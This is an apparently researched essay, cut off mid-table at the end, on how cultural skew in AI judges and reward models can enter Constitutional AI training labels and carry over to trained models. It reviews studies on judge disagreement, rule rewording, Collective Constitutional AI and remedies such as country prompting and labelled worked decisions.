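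Some of the disagreement probably comes from rules that don't apply. If a user asks for a soup recipe, a strict judge may fail the answer for not recognizing a right to equality, while a lenient judge may pass it because the subject never came up. The two judges don't necessarily have different values. He et al. note that Constitutional AI has no step for checking whether a rule is relevant.

The judges may also have interpreted the rules in consistent but different ways. In a separate test on 1,000 conversations, the researchers gave one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, 12 different instructions on how to interpret the rules. Its verdicts changed least on the equality rule, one of the two rules on which the five judges disagreed most. For a rule like this, the verdict may depend more on which model the developer chooses as judge than on how the developer tells it to interpret the rule.

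To find the judges' default readings, the team told each one to read the rules narrowly, keeping to the text, and then broadly, following their purpose. When the two instructions produced opposite verdicts on a conversation, the team checked which verdict matched the one the judge had given without either instruction. All five judges leaned toward broad readings on average, but most gave a narrow reading to the rule against harming or offending any non-Western cultural tradition.

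In the case of the job abroad, a narrow reader might object only to a response that mocked the duty to obey one's parents, while a broad reader might also object to one that ignored it. The narrow reading would then give non-Western traditions less protection, as one would expect from a WEIRD skew.

However, most judges also take a narrow reading of a general rule about being ethical and avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism. They may therefore read rules about offence and harm narrowly whichever culture is involved. A comparison with an identical rule about Western traditions would help distinguish these explanations, but Anthropic's constitution has no such rule.

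### Instructions for reading and rewritten rules

Courts limit disagreement partly through shared conventions for reading laws, and He and colleagues tried the same with AI judges. They took the five rules the judges disagreed on most and tested 12 instructions for reading them, mostly based on conventions from American law, on 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no such instruction.

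None of the 12 instructions worked for every rule. Most helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user. Only one helped with the rule about humanity's benefit, and most of the others increased disagreement overall.

The team also tried rewriting the rules. They measured disagreement with Shannon entropy,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of "yes" verdicts. H is 0 when all verdicts agree and 1 when they split evenly. A small model proposed new wordings, and Qwen2.5-32B judged the conversations with each of the 12 reading instructions. The scores therefore show how far 12 readings by one model agreed, not how far five models did. The table gives the averages over 5,000 conversations for the best rewritten versions.

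| Subject of the rule | Original wording | New wording | H before | H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | discourage and oppose | not promote or condone | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, independence, family and other rights | respect | not infringe upon | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought, expression and religion | respect | not contain content that violates | 0.317 | 0.051 |
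| Overall threats to humanity | minimize | prioritize actions that reduce | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | minimize | prioritize actions that reduce | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Disagreement was moderate even before the rewriting. If one of the 12 readings differed from the other 11 in every conversation, H would be about 0.41, close to the highest value in the table.

The first three changes turned a duty to do something into a duty to avoid something. A soup recipe doesn't oppose torture, but it doesn't promote it either, so under the new wording every reading should pass it. Much of the gain in agreement may therefore come from making the rules easier to satisfy. (One passage of the paper describes the change to the torture rule the other way round, but the wording of Anthropic's constitution supports the table.)

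Seven people checked whether the new wordings had substantially changed the rules' meaning, and most of them thought the versions in the table had not. Those versions came from a model that the team had trained to reduce disagreement while staying close to the original text. A simpler method, which prompted a model for new wordings and kept the one with the least disagreement, did not pass the check. It turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme".

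The same method made a subtler change to the rule about privacy, independence and family. The original lists independence and family without ranking them. The new version forbids harming "an individual's privacy" and lists family as part of that privacy. A judge applying this version to the job abroad could more easily treat the woman's family as one of her private interests than as people she has obligations to.

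### Agreement between judges and fidelity to the public

He et al. acknowledge that consistent verdicts may not match what the people who wrote the rule intended. This limitation is more serious when the models share a skew. If all five models favoured the woman's own choice, they would agree completely, but their labels would contradict the views of most people in the second public.

Yes-or-no verdicts can also hide a contested pair. Both responses about the job abroad are respectful, so every judge could pass both, and the judges' leanings would show only if they had to choose between the two. The results therefore show that the wording of rules often leaves room for interpretation, but not how many pairs are contested or which way the labels would lean.

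Rewriting rules to increase agreement among judges could even write their shared leaning into the principles. Suppose most judges already take "most respectful" to mean leaving the decision to the user. Replacing the principle with "Choose the response that leaves the decision to the user" would make them agree almost completely, but it would also impose their reading on the second public. That public could at least see the new wording and reject it, which is harder to do with an interpretation that exists only inside a model. He and colleagues recommend human review of rewritten rules, but the reviewers would have to include members of the public that wrote the principles to catch this problem.

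### Which principles models follow

Some principles also affect trained models more than others do. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained two versions of a small Llama model, one with 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution and one with 15 of those principles. They gave 300 requests to both versions and to the original model. For each principle, another small Llama model judged whether the trained version's response or the original's fitted it better. A win rate of 50% for the trained version means that training made no difference on that principle.

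| Principle | Win rate, model trained on 58 principles |
|---|---|
| Be least threatening or aggressive | 63% |
| Avoid giving medical advice | 62% |
| Avoid offending non-Western or less industrialized cultures (four principles) | 56–58% |
| Recognize a right to universal equality | 29% |
| Put the good of humanity before the assistant's interests | 25% |
| Show ethical awareness without sounding condescending | 23% |

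Kyrychenko and colleagues conclude that trained models follow specific prohibitions better than abstract, positive ideals. The pattern has exceptions, such as the lowest-scoring principle in the table, which they class as negatively framed. If the pattern holds in general, training on a principle like "most respectful" would have a weaker effect than training on a ban on insults.

The win rates also depend on how the judge interpreted each principle. The trained model appears to have become slightly less offensive to non-Western cultures, but a Llama model judged what counted as offensive. If that judge interpreted the principles narrowly, as most of the judges in the other study did, the trained model could have scored well while still offending people from those cultures.

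Positive wording did better in another test, which compared a prompted judge's choices with people's choices in existing datasets. The odds of a match were 27% higher for positively worded principles, roughly the difference between matching 55% and 61% of the time. But those people had not been applying the principles, so the test shows which wordings led the judge to choose as people generally do and doesn't measure how faithfully it applied them.

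A small check by Kyrychenko and colleagues hints that their judge may rely on its own preferences when a principle gives little guidance. They wrote 50 test cases, each with a request, a principle, and two responses, one of which fitted the principle better. The judge chose the better-fitting response 90% of the time. When the researchers swapped in principles written for other requests, it still chose the same response 77% of the time. If the new principles had been irrelevant and the judge had no preference of its own, the figure should have been about 50%.

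Kyrychenko and colleagues attribute this mainly to many of the principles also applying to the other requests. The judge may also have preferred one of the two responses whatever the principle, as the fourth premise would predict. That preference could have been for clearer writing rather than particular values, and this judge was a small model from 2024. The evidence that judges favour particular cultures' values comes instead from studies like that of Ghate and colleagues, whose judges tended to favour secular responses, but those judges were not applying principles written by members of the public.

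## From tilted labels to a trained model

The fifth premise is that tilted labels survive training and change what the final model does. A developer can reasonably hope that random mistakes will cancel out over many thousands of comparisons, but not mistakes that all lean the same way.

### Random errors and a consistent tilt

Suppose a judge labels 1,000 pairs on behalf of a public. In 700 of them, the principles settle the choice, and the judge and the public agree. The other 300 are contested pairs like the job abroad, where one response centres on the family and the other on the woman's own choice. The public would choose the family-centred response in 60% of the contested pairs (180), and the judge would choose it in 30% (90).

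A developer who checked only the judge's overall rate of agreement with the public would probably still think it reliable. If the judge's 90 family-centred choices all fall among the public's 180, the two disagree on only 90 pairs and agree on 91% of the total.

Suppose a second judge also agrees with the public on 91% of pairs, but its errors fall at random across all 1,000. Some errors replace a family-centred choice with the other response, and some do the opposite, so they largely cancel out. On average, this judge chooses the family-centred response in 58% of the contested pairs (0.6 × 0.91 + 0.4 × 0.09), close to the public's 60%. Chance would typically move that share by about 3 percentage points in a batch of 300 contested pairs, and by about 0.3 in a batch of 30,000.

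More data therefore brings the second judge's share closer to 58%. Extra labels from the first judge only bring its share closer to 30%, which increases the reward model's confidence in the wrong figure.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias". This is only a rule of thumb, because human labellers from one country can also share a tilt. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model can learn a structured bias from human labels, and that training against the reward model can then amplify that bias.

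### From the labels to the model's behaviour

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap that best fits a set of labels is the logarithm of the odds that a label favours one response over the other. The public's labels would give the family-centred response a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = +0.41. The first judge's labels would give it a gap of ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, so the tilt reverses the preference the reward model learns.

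The labels alone do not reveal this reversal. *BA-DPO* (2026), which proposes a training method that adjusts for annotators' biases, examines pairs of responses that differ in only one attribute. Everything else about their quality cancels, and the log-odds of a label equal the trained model's tilt toward the attribute plus the annotator's bias. Labels from one judge reveal only this sum. Labels from more judges would show how their biases differ, but not a bias they all share.

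The next step is reinforcement learning. In their statistical survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues write its goal as the highest average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training reached this goal exactly, the odds of the family-centred response would be

odds after training = odds before training × e^(gap / τ)

where τ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives each response half the time and τ is 0.5. Training on the public's labels multiplies the even odds by e^(0.41/0.5), or about 2.25, so the model gives the family-centred response 69% of the time. With the first judge's labels the figure is 16%. The table shows how often the model would give that response at other weights.

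| Penalty weight τ | Public's labels | Labels with random errors | Tilted judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 54% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 58% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 66% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 96% | under 0.1% |

The two judges agree with the public equally often, but at every weight, only the judge that errs at random produces a model close to the one trained on the public's labels. At a weight of 1, the model reproduces the shares in the labels, and lower weights exaggerate the lead of whichever response is ahead. At 0.1, a 60–40 split in the public's own labels becomes near unanimity in the model. The low weight causes this exaggeration, since no judge produced those labels.

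The result also depends on the starting model. If that model gave the family-centred response 30% of the time instead of 50%, training on the public's labels with a weight of 0.5 would raise this only to 49%. The final model would fall short of the public's 60% even without any label skew, so its lean alone could not show whether the judge caused the shortfall.

Real training stops before the exact optimum, and a reward model scores many features of a response at once. So the figures illustrate how a tilt spreads, but they don't predict its size in a real model.

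### Recording only the likelier choice

Recording only the judge's more likely choice can increase the tilt. Suppose the first judge gives the family-centred response a probability of 30% in every contested pair. If developers keep the probabilities, the learned gap is −0.85, as before. If they record only the more likely choice, the family-centred response loses all 300 pairs. A wider gap always fits these labels better, so training keeps widening it until developers stop the run or another constraint limits it.

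The effect is smaller when the probabilities vary. The judge might give the family-centred response 70% in 60 pairs and 20% in the other 240, which still averages 30%. Recording winners would give it 60 wins out of 300, or 20%. The gap would widen to −1.39, and with a weight of 0.5 the trained model would give that response 6% of the time instead of 16%. If the judge is almost certain about every pair, recording winners changes little.

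A judge that always records the majority's choice has the same problem, because it makes a divided public look unanimous. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the judge's preference probabilities and people's, so this judge would count as biased even though it never sides with the minority.

Anthropic's researchers encountered the problem in *Constitutional AI* (2022), where keeping the judge's probabilities gave much better results than recording only winners. When they had the judge reason step by step before answering, its reasoning usually settled on one response, so its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and models trained on them learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers eventually limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. They were training for harmlessness and did not measure cultural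 tilt, but asking a judge to reason first could amplify it in the same way.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* what they believe is the first language model trained on principles collected from the public. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran the experiment with 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because such people had given poor data in pilot runs.

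Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, including "The AI should be respectful of non-Western perspectives." Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates and statements that were irrelevant, offensive or nonsensical, 275 remained.

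The researchers chose among them using group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. A statement's score is the estimated chance that a member of the first group agrees with it, multiplied by the estimated chance that a member of the second group does. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.72. With 98% and 50%, it is 0.49, so strong support in one group can't make up for a split in the other.

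The researchers chose a cut-off of about 0.723 only because it gave the public's constitution as many distinct ideas (95) as the one Anthropic used for its Claude models. They then merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions to a judge. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

Huang and colleagues trained one model with this Public constitution and another with Anthropic's, which they call the Standard constitution. The two share about half of their concepts. The Public one emphasizes objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and more often describes what a model should do than what it should avoid. The rest of the training was the same, including the initial training text, the human feedback on helpfulness, the requests used for harmlessness and the random seeds.

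The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the Public model and 72.4% for the Standard) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On BBQ, a benchmark that asks questions with too little information and checks whether the answers rely on stereotypes, the Public model was less biased on all nine social dimensions. The reduction in bias was comparatively large for disability, which the Public constitution explicitly mentions.

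The researchers also used OpinionQA to compare the models with Americans ranging from very conservative to very liberal. The models' relative similarity to these groups did not measurably change. The Public model was 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to every group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

### Whether the unchanged lean points to the judge

One would expect this result if something other than the constitution determined the models' political lean. The judge is one possible cause, because the method was the same for both models and any lean in the judge would have affected both. If the judge applied the same values wherever a principle in either constitution was open to interpretation, the models would lean similarly.

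But the models also shared their initial training and their feedback on helpfulness, either of which could have produced the same lean without the judge. The extra refusals lowered the Public model's similarity to every group and could have hidden a small shift between groups. They may also have contributed to the good result on BBQ, where a model that declines to guess avoids the stereotype.

A judge that followed the Public constitution perfectly might also have left the ranking of political groups unchanged, because that constitution asks for balanced and unbiased responses, not for the opinions of the average American. The harmlessness training used requests meant to provoke harmful responses, so the judge may have seen few pairs in which the public's principles and its own values would have led to different choices. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that requests tailored to the public's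 principles might have worked better.

Most importantly for label skew, Huang and colleagues did not compare the judge's labels with the public's. They could have asked some participants to label a sample of the training pairs, which would have tested for label skew without training a model. They also had no direct measure of whether the models followed the principles, and they left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model.

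The experiment also compared groups within one country, so even a clear shift between American liberals and conservatives would have been little evidence of whether the model had moved toward Kenyan or Indonesian opinion. The result is compatible with a persistent WEIRD skew but offers no specific evidence for one. It shows that changing the written principles can alter a trained model when everything else stays the same, so the judge's skew does not cancel out the effect of what the public writes.

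### Global representation before and after training

Ryan and colleagues followed open models through the stages of training, which helps show when a lean appears. They found that training moved models toward American opinion relative to Chinese, Jordanian and Nigerian opinion, though the changes were fairly small. Llama 2's answers were initially 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, while the finished chat model's answers were 3.5 points closer to American opinion than to Nigerian opinion. The chat model learned from human preference labels, so an AI judge cannot explain its shift.

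They also tested how well models understood different kinds of English. Each model read the transcript of a game in which one player gave hints about a secret word, and had to guess the word. Before training, accuracy differed by about 1 percentage point between American, Indian and Nigerian speakers. Afterwards it differed by up to 17.1 points. Most of this change came from training on example responses, which raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 36.3 points for American speakers, 27.9 for Nigerian speakers and 20.3 for Indian speakers. Later training on preferences had a much smaller effect.

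The same study is one of the few to examine both a biased reward model and the language model trained with it. The reward model for Starling, a chat model from 2023, was trained on GPT-4's preference labels. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and used the reward model to score 181 countries as possible answers. Its average ranking of about 20 countries closely matched how favourably Americans rated them in a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93). It ranked the United States second, behind Morocco.

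Yet the Starling language model's ranking, based on the probability it assigned to each answer, correlated poorly with the reward model's and closely with those of other models built on Mistral. Ryan and colleagues conclude that when a subject does not come up in preference training, the reward model has little influence and the trained model keeps the leanings of its base model.

This is the best evidence against a simple version of the fifth premise, in which any lean in a reward model passes to the model it trains. The lean has to affect the scores of responses that training uses. In the invented example it does, because nearly a third of the pairs concern families and their wishes. A reward model with the same values would have much less effect if developers trained only on programming questions. The test also used ready-made sentences, so it could have missed changes in what Starling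 writes when it answers freely.

### Pairs that hardly differ in values

If two responses take the same position on the daughter and her parents, a judge cannot favour her side by choosing between them. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that the preferred and rejected responses in standard preference data often express nearly identical values. To track Llama and Qwen models through training, the study used 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each response as supporting, opposing or neutral on the issue.

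Training on example responses usually set a model's stance, sometimes very early. Training one Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its share of neutral responses about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. The researchers attribute the neutrality to GPT-3.5, which wrote the responses in WildChat. A model's values can therefore come from the model that wrote its training examples, before any judge compares two responses.

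Preference training then did little to alter these stances, according to Bhatia and colleagues. But on a dataset that GPT-4 had labelled, one method raised support on climate change by 20 percentage points and another by 27. Preference training could also reshape a model's stances when the researchers built response pairs that differed clearly in values. Even with the same labels, the outcome depended on the training method.

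In Constitutional AI, a cultural lean can therefore enter in the first phase, because the model trained on the rewritten responses later generates both options in each pair. If neither option suggests waiting for the parents' blessing, even a judge who shared the second public's values could not choose that advice.

### Training on controlled mixtures of opinion

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly tested how a tilt in training data affects a model. They took OpinionQA questions on which two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers, and rewrote each in 25 ways. They then built 11 training sets in which the share of examples matching the first group's answer rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

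All five training procedures made the models favour the larger side's answers by more than that side's share of the examples on questions the training covered, much as the invented model turned a 60% share into 69%. This preference also spread to questions the training did not cover, but it was weaker there. Having the models reason before answering kept their answers close to the proportions in the examples but did not remove the preference.

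The researchers gave Llama models different political leanings and then trained them again. Training on balanced example answers brought the models back to roughly equal agreement with both parties. Balanced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, left their leanings almost unchanged. DPO offset a strong leaning only when a clear majority of the answers in the data came from the opposing party. Even accurate labels from a public might therefore fail to shift a model if they came last in training.

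The lean could also pass to another model through material unrelated to opinions. Llama models with opposite leanings answered questions about common sense, general knowledge and mathematics, and smaller models were trained on those answers. In every comparison, the smaller models differed in the same direction as the models that produced their training data. Even a correct count of contested pairs may therefore understate a model's influence when its output becomes training data. But the smaller models learned from written answers, and an AI judge's choices between two responses may pass on less of its values.

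### Tests that vary only the judge

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the judge. Liu and colleagues varied the answers in the training data, Huang and colleagues varied the constitution, and Ryan and colleagues compared released models that differed in several ways at once. In the earlier experiments, Christian and colleagues kept the labels the same and changed only the reward model's base model.

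Zhang and colleagues came closest to isolating the judge's effect, because they trained with 17 reward models and kept everything else the same. Their result is good evidence that differences between judges can carry over to the trained model, but it concerns knowledge of customs more than preferences.

A direct test would train three models from the same starting model, using the same principles and pairs of responses but different labels. The first set of labels would come from members of the public and the second from the AI judge. The third would be the public's labels with random errors added until they matched the originals only as often as the judge's labels did. Researchers would then compare the three trained models on new contested requests. If the premise is right, the models trained on the public's labels and on the randomly altered labels should behave alike, and the model trained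 on the judge's labels should differ from both in the direction of the judge's lean.

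## What reduces the skew, and what that may cost

### Country prompting

The easiest remedy for a judge's cultural skew is country prompting, which takes one added sentence and no training. In an early test, Tao and colleagues told OpenAI's models to answer as an average person from a named country. For most countries, this brought the models' answers closer to those of people who live there. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) examined how much the wording of that sentence matters. They put 101 WVS questions to four models for 13 combinations of language and country, such as English in Kenya and Arabic in Jordan.

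Some prompts gave the user's country ("I am from Kenya"). Others assigned a persona ("Answer as if you are from Kenya") or asked for a prediction ("How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?"). A fourth kind used the local language but named no country. For each prompt, the researchers calculated

gain = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

where H is the distribution of people's answers, R is the model's answer to the prompt, B is its answer in English with no country named, and d is a distance from 0 to 1. A positive gain means that the prompt brought the model closer to the people.

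| Model | Distance with no country named | Gain, local language only | Gain, user's country | Gain, persona | Gain, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.343 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.312 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.366 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.317 | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, but it removed only about a fifth of the distance for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, 11% for Qwen and 6% for Claude. Gemini's result excludes the 21% of cases in which the model gave no usable answer.

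Part of the remaining distance arises because the researchers compared a single answer from the model with the answers of a whole public. If 60% of a country's people say yes and 40% say no, a model that says yes is still 0.4 away from the public.

The gains were largest for countries whose values differ widely from those of English-speaking countries, such as Jordan, Egypt and India, and for questions about religion. For Britain, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4 gained at most 0.025, and Qwen moved further away. The models seem to capture large cultural differences roughly but smaller ones poorly. They also did poorly on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4, for instance, missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report.

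When researchers asked models to predict how Arab publics would answer, the responses of all four general models moved closer to people's actual answers. Those of Jais, a model built for Arabic, moved further away (−0.022).

These results favour a rule that an AI judge should assess respect by the standards of the user's community, because applying it means predicting what that community would think. But predicting how Jordanians rate the importance of God is easier than predicting which of two letters of advice they would prefer, and the gains were modest even on the easier task.

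More personal detail does not necessarily help. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, gave two small open models descriptions of real American respondents to the WVS, covering up to eight traits such as age, religion and income. Across more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs, the descriptions did not clearly improve the overall match between the models' answers and the respondents' answers, and often made it worse. Answers to most questions changed little, but they were heavily distorted for a few questions and some underrepresented groups.

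### Whether every country benefits

A remedy can raise average accuracy and still widen the gap between countries. Suppose a model's answers match one country at 0.60 and another at 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If a new prompt raises the scores to 0.62 and 0.80, the average improves, but the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.18.

Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, looked for such gaps in 59 countries. They told nine open models to answer 160 WVS questions as members of 2,420 groups, each defined by a country and two other traits, such as age and income. They scored accuracy by how much the model's answer probabilities overlapped with the group's answers. They measured inequality by dividing the standard deviation of the countries' accuracies by the mean, so 0 would mean equal accuracy everywhere.

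The models matched people in richer and more technologically advanced countries better, even though every prompt named the country. The most accurate model, GLM-4-9B, had an average accuracy of 0.739 but an inequality of 0.049, compared with 0.029 for the most equal model, ChatGLM3-6B. A developer who picks a judge for its average accuracy could therefore pick one that works poorly for some of the people whose writing it judges.

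Jian and colleagues also trained models on preference labels, but this did not systematically improve accuracy or equality. Human labels generally preserved accuracy better than AI labels did. This is limited evidence that AI labels make a model worse at representing the public, though the comparison did not involve principles written by the public.

### Describing a group to a reward model

Both of these studies tested models that answer questions, and a trained reward model may not respond to a prompt the same way. Elle tried three ways of describing an American social group to reward models before scoring their opinions. The first was a short self-description, such as "I was born as a female." The second was an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and the third was a survey question about the trait, with its answer, placed before the main question.

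None of the three reliably brought a reward model closer to the group, and most reward models matched the group better without the description. On StereoSet, the stereotype test described earlier, the descriptions made two reward models more likely to prefer stereotyped text and one less likely.

Elle writes that almost none of the effects were statistically significant, but also reports p < 0.001 for each kind of description. The effect sizes, between 0.06 and 0.15, are more informative than the p-values, because even a negligible difference becomes significant with enough comparisons. If these reward models' scores varied little, that could also have hidden some of the effect.

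The experiment used older reward models and did not test foreign publics, so it does not rule out country prompting for newer models. It does suggest giving the instruction to the prompted judge that makes the labels. That judge has some ability to use a country's name, whereas a reward model that scores responses later may ignore it.

### Training on a public's own preferences

Training on labels from the public might change a reward model's leanings even if prompts do not. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues started with general reward models and trained a separate version for each of seven countries: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The labels came from people in those countries who had rated chatbot responses for the PRISM dataset.

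Their method has two steps. The first removes pairs on which the general reward model already agrees with the country's people, since these teach it little about the country. The second gives each remaining pair a weight:

weight = min(e^((r₊ − r₋)/β), 1)

r₊ is the general reward model's score for the response people preferred, r₋ is its score for the response they rejected, and β controls how fast the weight falls. With β = 1, a pair's weight is 100% if the two scores are equal, 37% if the rejected response scores 1 point higher, and 5% if it scores 3 points higher.

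The table shows results for a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, averaged over the seven countries. The last column covers only pairs on which people disagreed with the general reward model.

| Training | Agreement with people, all pairs | Agreement, disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None (general reward model) | 58.6% | 0% by definition |
| All of the country's labels, equally weighted | 62.1% | 27.4% |
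| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The full method was only 1.3 points better than ordinary training on the country's labels. On Tülu 3, a newer and larger reward model, the best variant beat ordinary training by 0.1 points, and the full method did slightly worse than ordinary training. Filtering alone scored below chance, probably because a reward model trained only on cases where it disagreed with people learns to reverse its earlier choices even where people agreed with them.

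In a separate test on GlobalOpinionQA, average similarity to four countries rose from 83% to 90%. But Oh and colleagues left out New Zealand and Israel because ordinary training had done better there, and the result for Australia fell slightly. The test also converts scores into shares of opinion, so some of the gain could come from a change in how spread out the scores are.

The weighting has a more serious drawback for a public that wants its own principles applied. Oh and colleagues reduce the influence of strong disagreements because these may come from careless labelling or extreme opinions. But if the general reward model has a WEIRD skew, the skew also does the most damage where disagreement is strong. Suppose the model scores a response that centres on the woman's own choice 3 points above one that suggests waiting for her parents' blessing. Twenty labels from people who prefer the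 second response would then count about as much as one ordinary label. In the experiment, the fully trained reward model still gave the higher score to the response people had rejected in 71% of the disputed pairs.

The data also limit what the method can show. All the conversations were in English, including those from Chile and Mexico, and the researchers included countries with little more than 20 participants. People within a country disagree with each other, so no single reward model could match them all.

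Even so, the experiment shows that a public's labels can change a reward model's scores, which a description of the public did not do. The main drawback is that people have to label pairs as well as write principles.

### Panels and debates

Using several AI judges costs less than recruiting members of the public, but a panel removes only the errors its members do not share. Suppose each of five judges mislabels 20% of pairs, and their errors are independent. The majority is then wrong on only about 6% of pairs. Suppose instead that all the pairs resemble the case of the job abroad, and a shared lean leads each judge to disagree with the public's choice 60% of the time. The majority is then wrong 68% of the time, so voting makes the skew worse.

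In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested panels of judges in medicine and science. They trained copies of one small model, using judges to score its responses against lists of criteria. With the same criteria but five different judges, the copies scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on a medical benchmark, so the choice of judge alone can alter a trained model. Training on the average of two judges' scores gave a result of 0.307, between the results from training with each judge alone.

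The best panel reached 0.364. It gave more weight to the more confident judge and ignored responses on which the two judges strongly disagreed. On the science benchmark, the gain over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

Discarding cases where judges disagree could do harm on cultural questions. If one judge interprets "respectful" as the public that wrote it does and another interprets it as Americans do, the filter discards the cases in which the first judge would have corrected the second. It keeps the cases on which the judges agree, including those where they share a skew. Liu and colleagues warn that their method does not eliminate shared biases and that the filter may discard cases in which only one judge has noticed a safety problem. They did not test either effect.

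A developer could try to make a panel more diverse by giving its members different cultural personas. In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one model answers a question as five characters: Western, East Asian, African, Middle Eastern and South Asian. Each character then reads the others' answers and revises its own to find common ground, and the model combines the revised answers into a single response.

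The researchers tried this with GPT-4o on 100 English questions about food, festivals, manners and other customs. Eight AI evaluators checked whether each response favoured a culture. On average, they found no cultural bias in 57.6% of the debated responses, compared with 47.6% of ordinary ones. But the evaluators differed so much that the average is hard to interpret. The share of debated responses judged free of bias ranged from 11% for a Llama model to 99% for GLM-4.

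Tan and colleagues also want the debate to produce responses that favour no culture, while the authoring public may want its judge to take its own customs into account. A compromise about the job abroad might not be any public's first choice, even if every character accepts it. And because one model plays all five characters, they can share its mistakes about, say, South Asian families.

### Worked decisions

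Another remedy is to show the AI judge contested pairs that members of the public that wrote the rules have already labelled. Courts similarly narrow a law's meaning by deciding cases under it. The labels record how the public reads a rule, whereas rewriting the rule until AI judges agree can impose the judges' own reading.

A few labelled cases could in principle overcome a judge's strong lean. Suppose a judge is 80% confident that "respectful" means respecting the daughter's choice first and 20% confident that it means respecting her parents first. Suppose also that a member of the public would choose the family-centred response 20% of the time if the first reading is right and 75% of the time if the second is right. Each label favouring that response multiplies the odds of the first reading by 0.20/0.75, or about 0.27. An ideal reasoner's confidence in the first reading would fall from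 80% to 52% after one such label, 22% after two and 7% after three.

If people would label a pair the same way under both readings, it would leave the judge's confidence at 80%, so the cases have to be contested. Developers could look for them among pairs that a judge labels differently when it predicts what people in different countries would choose.

Real models may learn less from examples than an ideal reasoner would. The closest evidence is from Jian and colleagues, who included in the prompt a group's actual answers to three related survey questions. This improved both accuracy and equality more often than asking in the local language did. But when Lee and colleagues compared American and Chinese images, models were still lenient after seeing five rated examples.

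Labelled cases also don't show which details mattered. A public that wants a 24-year-old daughter to wait for her parents' blessing might think differently about a son or a woman of 40. More cases would settle some of these questions, though people can never label every combination of details. If the public is divided, the labels should give the percentage who chose each answer, not just the majority's choice.

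Developers who put worked decisions in the prompt can also hold back some of the labelled cases and use them to test whether the method has worked, whereas a country prompt or a panel comes with no such test.

### Whether a less WEIRD model protects rights less

All these remedies assume that less skew is better. But some values more common in WEIRD countries, such as equality between men and women, are also human rights principles, and a model that moved away from WEIRD opinion might uphold them less. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) tested this by having GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, BLOOM and Qwen answer World Values Survey questions.

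To measure how WEIRD each model was, researchers ranked countries by how closely the model's answers matched those of people living there. They then calculated the rank correlation between this ranking and the countries' rankings on each WEIRD trait (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). BLOOM and Qwen were the least WEIRD on most traits.

Three of the models (GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM) then served as judges. They read each answer alongside the articles of a human rights document and decided whether the answer violated any of them. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three judges voted that way. The documents were the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the ASEAN Human Rights Declaration for Southeast Asia, the Arab Charter on Human Rights and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. The table gives the percentage of answers counted as violations.

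| Model | Correlation with being Western | Universal | ASEAN | Arab | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
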